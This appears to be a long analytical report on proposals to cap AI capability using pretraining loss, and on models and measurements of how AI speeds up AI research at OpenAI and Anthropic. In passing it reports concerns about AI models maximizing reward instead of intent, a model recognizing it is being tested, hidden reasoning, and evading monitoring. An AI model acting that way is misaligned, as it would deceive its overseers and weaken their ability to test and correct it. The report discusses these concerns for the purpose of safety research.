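A limit on AI "relative to people" needs a human reference point, though, and perplexity lacks one. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation of a model's IQ, but unlike an IQ score, it is not based on a human sample. We could calculate programmers' perplexity by asking them to bet on the next token in a file, but we would learn little from the result, since someone can write excellent code without being good at predicting tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Thezvi's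 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which value in the past either. We could set a definite limit of 0.70, but we couldn't say how far above people it was.

Measuring how well a model predicts text still depends on human choices, because people choose the text. OpenAI's published figures are for its own internal code, and Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on. Anthropic uses different data, and its figures are much lower. Nobody would conclude that Claude 1, from March 2023, is a better model than Astra because its loss was 0.313, less than half of Astra's 0.761.

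The way a program splits text into tokens also affects perplexity. If "ice" and "cream" are separate tokens and a model gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If "ice cream" is one token with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

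Gaps in loss are as hard to interpret as gaps on the ECI. No reader, however intelligent, could predict everything that comes next in a text, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.65, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and expects smaller improvements to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

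### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength, but argues that it would make a poor limit.

One reason, which Pachocki had also conceded, is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 reports:

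| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is the most convincing part of Kaplan's case, since it depends only on the order of the scores, which the index measures well.

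Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is to stay within a limit. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To get a lower ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the lie.

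The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to start with smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended. As evidence that larger pretrained models may be safer, Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores (lower is better) in order of increasing model size: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, which may explain its lower score. Kaplan admits that the evidence is preliminary and that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is OpenAI's concern.

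According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, other critics, researchers at Google DeepMind, object that a low perplexity score doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that perfectly predicted a website full of medical myths would have very low perplexity on that site.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people are still involved in it. Measuring the speed-up still uses people as a reference, because it is relative to what staff would achieve without AI.

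### Which purposes need a human reference

Much of AI science can do without a human standard. To find out which of two training methods works better, researchers can train a model with each and compare the models' losses on the same held-out text. They need human data when the question involves people, such as whether a model learns a new game as quickly as a person does.

Forecasters can also predict the next model's loss or ECI score from those of earlier models. But no value on either scale corresponds to being able to do an accountant's or an AI researcher's job, so a forecast about either job needs evidence of what people in that job do and how well they do it.

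A regulator deciding which companies have to file safety reports mainly needs a threshold that is easy to check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26 operations of computation in a training run, which involves no comparison with people. Such a threshold can stop reflecting what models can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic now recommends a threshold a tenth as high. Regulators therefore have to keep checking the threshold against what models can do, and for some harms, that means checking what people could do without the models.

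Safety thresholds differ in whether they need a human reference. A model's ability to escape its developers' monitoring should be measured against the monitoring system, and the model can be dangerous even if it is far worse than people at most other tasks. To judge whether a model would help amateurs build a weapon, testers need to know how far amateurs get without it. A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a human reference by definition. To set such a limit, Altman and Brockman would have to supplement perplexity with tests that people also take, and decide which people should take them.

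## How human labour turns into AI research progress

Forecasters who expect AI progress to speed up once AI reaches human level are usually thinking of AI that can do an AI researcher's job. But an AI that does a researcher's work ten times faster won't make research go ten times faster, because research needs more than labour.

To test an idea for a better way to train models, a researcher needs experiment code, which AI can now write quickly. The researcher also needs research compute, meaning chips to run the experiment on, and has to wait for the result. Researchers usually have more ideas than they have the compute to test, so someone has to judge which ones to try.

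*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models. Some results also take a long time because a large training run can last three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

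### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a rule, Amdahl's law, for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

Speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the fraction of the work that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and analysis and two for waiting. If AI makes the coding and analysis instant, the project still takes two weeks, so it goes at most five times faster. If AI makes them ten times faster instead, the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 3.6 times faster. That is already most of the possible gain, and even a perfect AI could save only another 0.8 weeks without shortening the wait.

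Amdahl's law assumes that researchers do the same project in the same way. But someone who can write code instantly will write more of it, perhaps to run smaller experiments or stop hopeless ones early, and the wait for results will shrink too. Duraisamy admits that the analysis is simplistic. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. With Amdahl's law, we can vary the share and the productivity, but the strength of the bottlenecks is assumed.

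### Four meanings of "uplift"

AI companies often use one number, such as "fourfold productivity uplift", to describe how much AI helps their staff. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four things such a number could mean.

| Notion | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work, without AI, to achieve what they achieve with it? |
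| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff, with similar skills but no AI, would the company need? |
| Speed-up on current tasks | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, did AI do? |

Different measures of AI's contribution can give very different results for the same week of work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. AI now makes coding ten times faster, and the researcher still spends 20 hours on it, producing what would once have taken 200 hours. Without AI, the week's work would take 220 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up on current tasks is 5.5-fold. The AI's share of the work is arguably 200 hours out of 220, or 91%, although the researcher spent 20 hours telling it what to do.

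The serial acceleration depends on how useful the extra code is. If every line is as valuable as before, it is again 5.5. If the extra code is worthless, the researcher would do better to go back to the old mix of work, which now takes 22 hours a week instead of 40, for a serial acceleration of 1.8. The true value is probably between the two, since people use AI for many things they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

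Multiplying the number of researchers (parallel acceleration) speeds up research less than multiplying their speed by the same factor (serial acceleration), because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that hiring n times as many people is equivalent to making everyone n^0.7 times faster when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, but only n^0.3 times faster when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At these rates, quadrupling the staff is equivalent to making everyone about 2.6 times faster in the smaller company and 1.5 times faster in the larger one.

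Anthropic reported a fourfold figure from a staff survey in April 2026 but did not make clear what the figure measured. Greenblatt guessed that the serial acceleration was a factor of about 1.55.

### From faster staff to faster AI progress

To convert serial acceleration into AI progress, Greenblatt starts from a simple case. If everyone at a company worked X times faster and had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times faster. He then guesses how much of this would come from each input:

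Research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Research speed is a Cobb-Douglas function of two inputs, both equal to 1 today. One input is labour, which here means the serial acceleration. Each input's exponent shows how much it affects research speed. Raising labour by 1% raises research speed by about 0.55%.

With fourfold labour and the same compute, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75. This is the immediate effect, before ideas get harder to find and before better AI improves the researchers further.

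Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent | Research speed with fourfold labour | AI progress with fourfold labour | Serial acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic made the much more conservative estimate that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If it observed a fourfold serial acceleration, the threshold for doubling would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe, since by his formula a 40-fold acceleration would make AI progress more than five times faster. Even with a labour exponent of 0.3, progress would more than double. He mentions that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with a threshold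 of around 8.

The two estimates are easier to reconcile if the survey answers were too high. Ten times a true serial acceleration of 1.55 is about 15, which is between the thresholds for exponents of 0.3 and 0.55. Greenblatt also accepts that Anthropic may have meant a survey answer of 40, which needn't correspond to any particular acceleration.

Spending offers some evidence about the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's exponent should equal its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. But spending more on salaries adds people rather than making each person faster, so a third is probably too low for serial acceleration. If having n times as many people is equivalent to having the same people work n^0.7 times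 as fast, a one-third share of spending implies a serial exponent of a third divided by 0.7, or about 0.48. With the same one-third share, four times as many people would make AI progress about 1.6 times faster.

### When compute sets a ceiling

A Cobb-Douglas function sets no upper limit on the speed of research, so it implies that enough labour could make research arbitrarily fast on today's chips. This hardly matters when modelling a fourfold acceleration, but it matters a great deal when modelling millions of AI researchers. If they had to share one laptop, for example, most of them would presumably be waiting to use it.

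Economists use a more general formula to allow for this, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The inputs are substitutes, like gas and electric heating, when σ is above 1, and complements, like taxis and drivers, when it is below 1. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

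Suppose the two weights are equal, ρ is −0.5 and compute stays at 1. With tenfold labour, research speed is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−0.5)^−2, or about 2.3, and with hundredfold labour it is about 3.3. As labour grows further, its term shrinks toward zero, so research speed approaches a limit of 0.5^−2, or 4.

| ρ | σ | Tenfold labour | Hundredfold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
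| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the case where ρ is −1. If half of the work becomes instant, the whole goes twice as fast, as in the top row.

The same formula can describe tasks instead of labour and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks of AI research as complements, some of which only people can do. The human tasks can then slow research, just as a shortage of chips can. If AI writes all the code but people still have to judge which experiments to run, the time they take may limit the pace of research.

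### Estimating the elasticity from company spending

Nobody knows σ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it using data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 1 if a company doubles its compute per employee and 2 if it quadruples it.

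The baseline version, with labour and raw compute as inputs, gives a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't cap progress.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. They did this because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so useful experiments need more compute as the leading models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

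The estimates differ because raw compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from wages toward compute. This suggests that they were replacing labour with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or that they couldn't do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
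|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the near-frontier version but not quite of the other, where changing the compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Labour and compute would then be weak complements instead of strong substitutes.

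The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The assumption also seems to conflict with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, though the two figures may define "training" differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if it changed from year to year.

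The baseline version has better data. However, adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Would a shortage of compute stop an acceleration?

Some skeptics use estimates from other industries because there is no good estimate for AI research. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, or ρ at −0.4. With equal weights, unlimited labour would then make research at most six times faster. Tom Davidson discusses this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed.

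Davidson gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by a factor of thousands or more. Their estimates also cover hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one.

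Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well, but its owners might build the next factory differently. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

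He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. According to Chan and colleagues, skeptics respond that efficient algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so companies can run no more experiments near that size than before.

Davidson replies that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which progress can't outpace the number of such experiments, but weaker evidence against milder versions, because the number of researchers grew at the same time. Chan and colleagues also warn that some of the apparent improvement in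 algorithms may have depended on rising compute.

Much therefore depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to predict how well much larger ones will perform. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small gains with little. A team that could run only small experiments might have underrated it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed.

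Finally, Davidson argues that the ceilings are unrealistically low. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, make all software more efficient, and look for methods that need few experiments. He finds it implausible that all this would make research less than ten times faster, so he rejects values of ρ below about −0.3. This argument rests on his judgement of what researchers could achieve, not on measurement, and he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

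Davidson thinks that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value in this range matters little at first. With equal weights on labour and compute, however, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times faster if ρ is 0 and 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2. In 2025, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defined such an explosion as a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

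### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to ask how much AI research would suffer if labour were worse, rather than how much it would gain if labour were better. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, equal to running an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for ten million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
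| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company today | All close to the best in the world |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore purely technical differences, such as whether a long training run would fit into SlowCorp's week.

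They think NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if cutting the quantity and quality of labour makes research at least ten times slower, a similar increase should make it at least ten times faster. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be about 20 times faster.

The last step, from effective labour to research progress, depends on the production function. If we use their figures for the value of extra staff and ignore quality, SlowCorp has about 150 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula then makes SlowCorp 16 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 16 times faster. A CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.5 makes SlowCorp 45 times slower but AutomatedCorp only 3.4 times faster. Someone can therefore be sure that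 SlowCorp would do very badly and still consistently doubt that AutomatedCorp would achieve much.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping just above the level of today's researchers. Aliens 50 times slower than us could go through the same thought experiment and wrongly conclude that working at our speed would hardly help them.

Greenblatt and Lifland themselves, however, raise a reason to expect some coincidence. Companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, so neither should be very scarce compared with the other. Similarly, a wheat farmer with enough land and water would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much.

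They doubt that this makes much difference, because companies can't hire researchers who think 50 times faster at any price. They also note that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, so labour and compute can't both be useful only within a narrow range. This point is strong if progress depends on raw compute, but much weaker if it depends on near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown in the same way.

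Our intuitions about SlowCorp may also be too pessimistic. It would have more than 600,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has developed methods for such a company. If it had always had so few people and so many chips, it would probably have automated most of its experiments long ago. But the same reasoning supports the case for AutomatedCorp, since a company with abundant labour and scarce chips could adapt its methods too.

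Experiments would be better evidence than intuitions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is too small to show how well labour substitutes for compute. With equal weights, twice the labour makes research 41% faster under Cobb-Douglas and 37% faster if ρ is −0.5, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. Cutting some teams' compute to a hundredth would be more informative, because they would keep a tenth of their speed under Cobb-Douglas but only a thirtieth if ρ is −0.5.

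### What AI researchers add at equal quality

AutomatedCorp has several advantages even if its AI researchers are no better than the best people. One is that it can copy them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for roughly a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI researchers of expert quality would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

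AI researchers can also work faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock. It also accounts for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker models that already have the context a human colleague would need to be briefed on. Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately.

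For the same total hours of work, having faster researchers speeds up research much more than having more of them. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers, working 50 times faster than people, do as many hours of work as 10 million researchers at normal speed. By Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents, the fast researchers are equivalent to a serial acceleration of about 160 times compared with NormalCorp's staff, and the 10 million slower ones to about 10 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would be 16 times faster with the fast researchers and less than 4 times faster with the slower ones.

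A very large workforce might do even worse than this suggests. Many copies of the same model may have the same ideas, a problem that Greenblatt and Lifland assume AutomatedCorp has solved. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because nobody can plan the next experiment before seeing the last result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that conventional models of an intelligence explosion leave out this limit on parallel work.

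AI systems that do research also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its AI researchers, which leaves less for testing their ideas. Thinking faster also doesn't make the chips faster, so to a researcher that works 50 times faster than a person, a three-month training run would seem to last more than twelve years. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid some of this waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

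## What has been measured of AI's effect on AI research

The multipliers in these models are mostly guesses. Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace them with measurements, first by timing individual programmers with and without AI, and later by examining the internal records of whole companies. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain in productivity, so the method behind each number matters greatly.

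### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR ran the first careful experiment in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract, which compares the result with what people expected:

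| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterward | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

Random assignment makes this a strong design. If developers chose when to use AI, they would use it on the tasks that suit it, and any measured benefit would then partly reflect that the tasks done with AI were easier.

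The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2025) examined 20 features of the experiment that might explain the slowdown and doubted that the design was mainly responsible, but also called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. That setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their projects so well.

The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect may matter for longer than the slowdown itself. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. Even though they had just done the work themselves, they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Most of what AI companies have published about productivity relies on similar estimates from their staff.

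METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and reported on the data in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Trials like this are the best method for measuring AI's effect, but they had become difficult to run because AI had become more useful. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without it, so they stayed away or held back the tasks where it would have helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

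### What the same money buys

A company can also ask whether to spend the next dollar of its research budget on people or AI. In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which AI agents still achieve more than people would for the same money. Suppose each 1% improvement costs $2,500 when people do the work, while an agent achieves the first 1% for $500 but then makes no further progress. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people achieve more on any larger budget.

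METR applied the measure to a contest in training a model as fast as possible. People had spent about $2,500 per 1% gain, and agents were better value than people only up to a limit somewhere between $0 and $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%. By then METR had reported time horizons of around half a day for agents, so agents that could finish long, well-defined tasks were still poor value for slightly improving a difficult result.

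This is one contest, and the price of AI work changes quickly. A company might also pay more for agents than for people because it can't hire enough good people. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These amounts cover many tasks, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so we can't tell from them whether the agents were worth the money.

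### Anthropic's tests of research skills

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes several tests of particular steps in research. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

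In another test, Anthropic gave a group of agents a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000 in compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

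Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed other models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, a model with average judgement should win more than half of these comparisons. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, although another copy of Claude judged the comparisons.

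These are all tests of ability. A model can do very well on them and still have little effect on a company's research if the company already had enough people to do the steps they test.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

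Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but no manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes should not count as four years of progress on AI.

Kwa, writing for himself and not for METR, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies about researchers. He starts by noting that faster coding couldn't raise the amount of code by much if the rest of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck. Suppose every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time thinking, which doubles both their results and their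 code. For code to grow eightfold, coding would have had to take at least seven eighths of their time before.

That seems too high for researchers, so the assumptions are probably wrong. Code may partly replace other work, for example when someone tries five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the research output if coding took half of all time, and about 1.7 times if it took a quarter. Or much of the new code may be worth little. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that now tests more product ideas, and tests them faster, but finds good ones about as often as before.

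### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The estimate covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, a condition meant to exclude low-value extra work. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

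In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the serial labour acceleration was 1.55, well below the fourfold estimate, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the staff overrated AI's effect by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's study did, the fourfold estimate would shrink to about 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

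In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's review, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

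METR also objected to the argument, saying that Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research completely and so had missed the possibility that AI might speed research up a lot while people still did part of it.

By the autumn, estimates from Anthropic's staff had risen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

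OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who values a team of 60 with agents as much as a team of 100 without them values the agents about as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. If agents made each person 12 times as productive, a team could lose 90% of its members and still get more done than the full team would without agents.

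The two surveys cover different companies and different models, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues in any survey. Still, the trade question is probably closer to what a model of research needs, because it makes people think about what they would lose, whereas "How many times more productive are you?" has no natural upper limit. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, 101 people answered, and the specialists OpenAI spoke to said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one member of the pretraining team credited an agent with important ideas.

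Records of researchers' activity avoid the problem of self-assessment. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This suggests that agents are relieving a real constraint, but the increase could also come from the company buying more chips.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

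METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most thorough study so far, examined how fast the models themselves were improving. From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI.

Anthropic gave METR a lot of information. METR's list, quoted by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's algorithmic improvements, the computing power used for training, headcount, surveys by team, spending on agents, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic declined a few requests.

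In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they relied on removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives the full statement.

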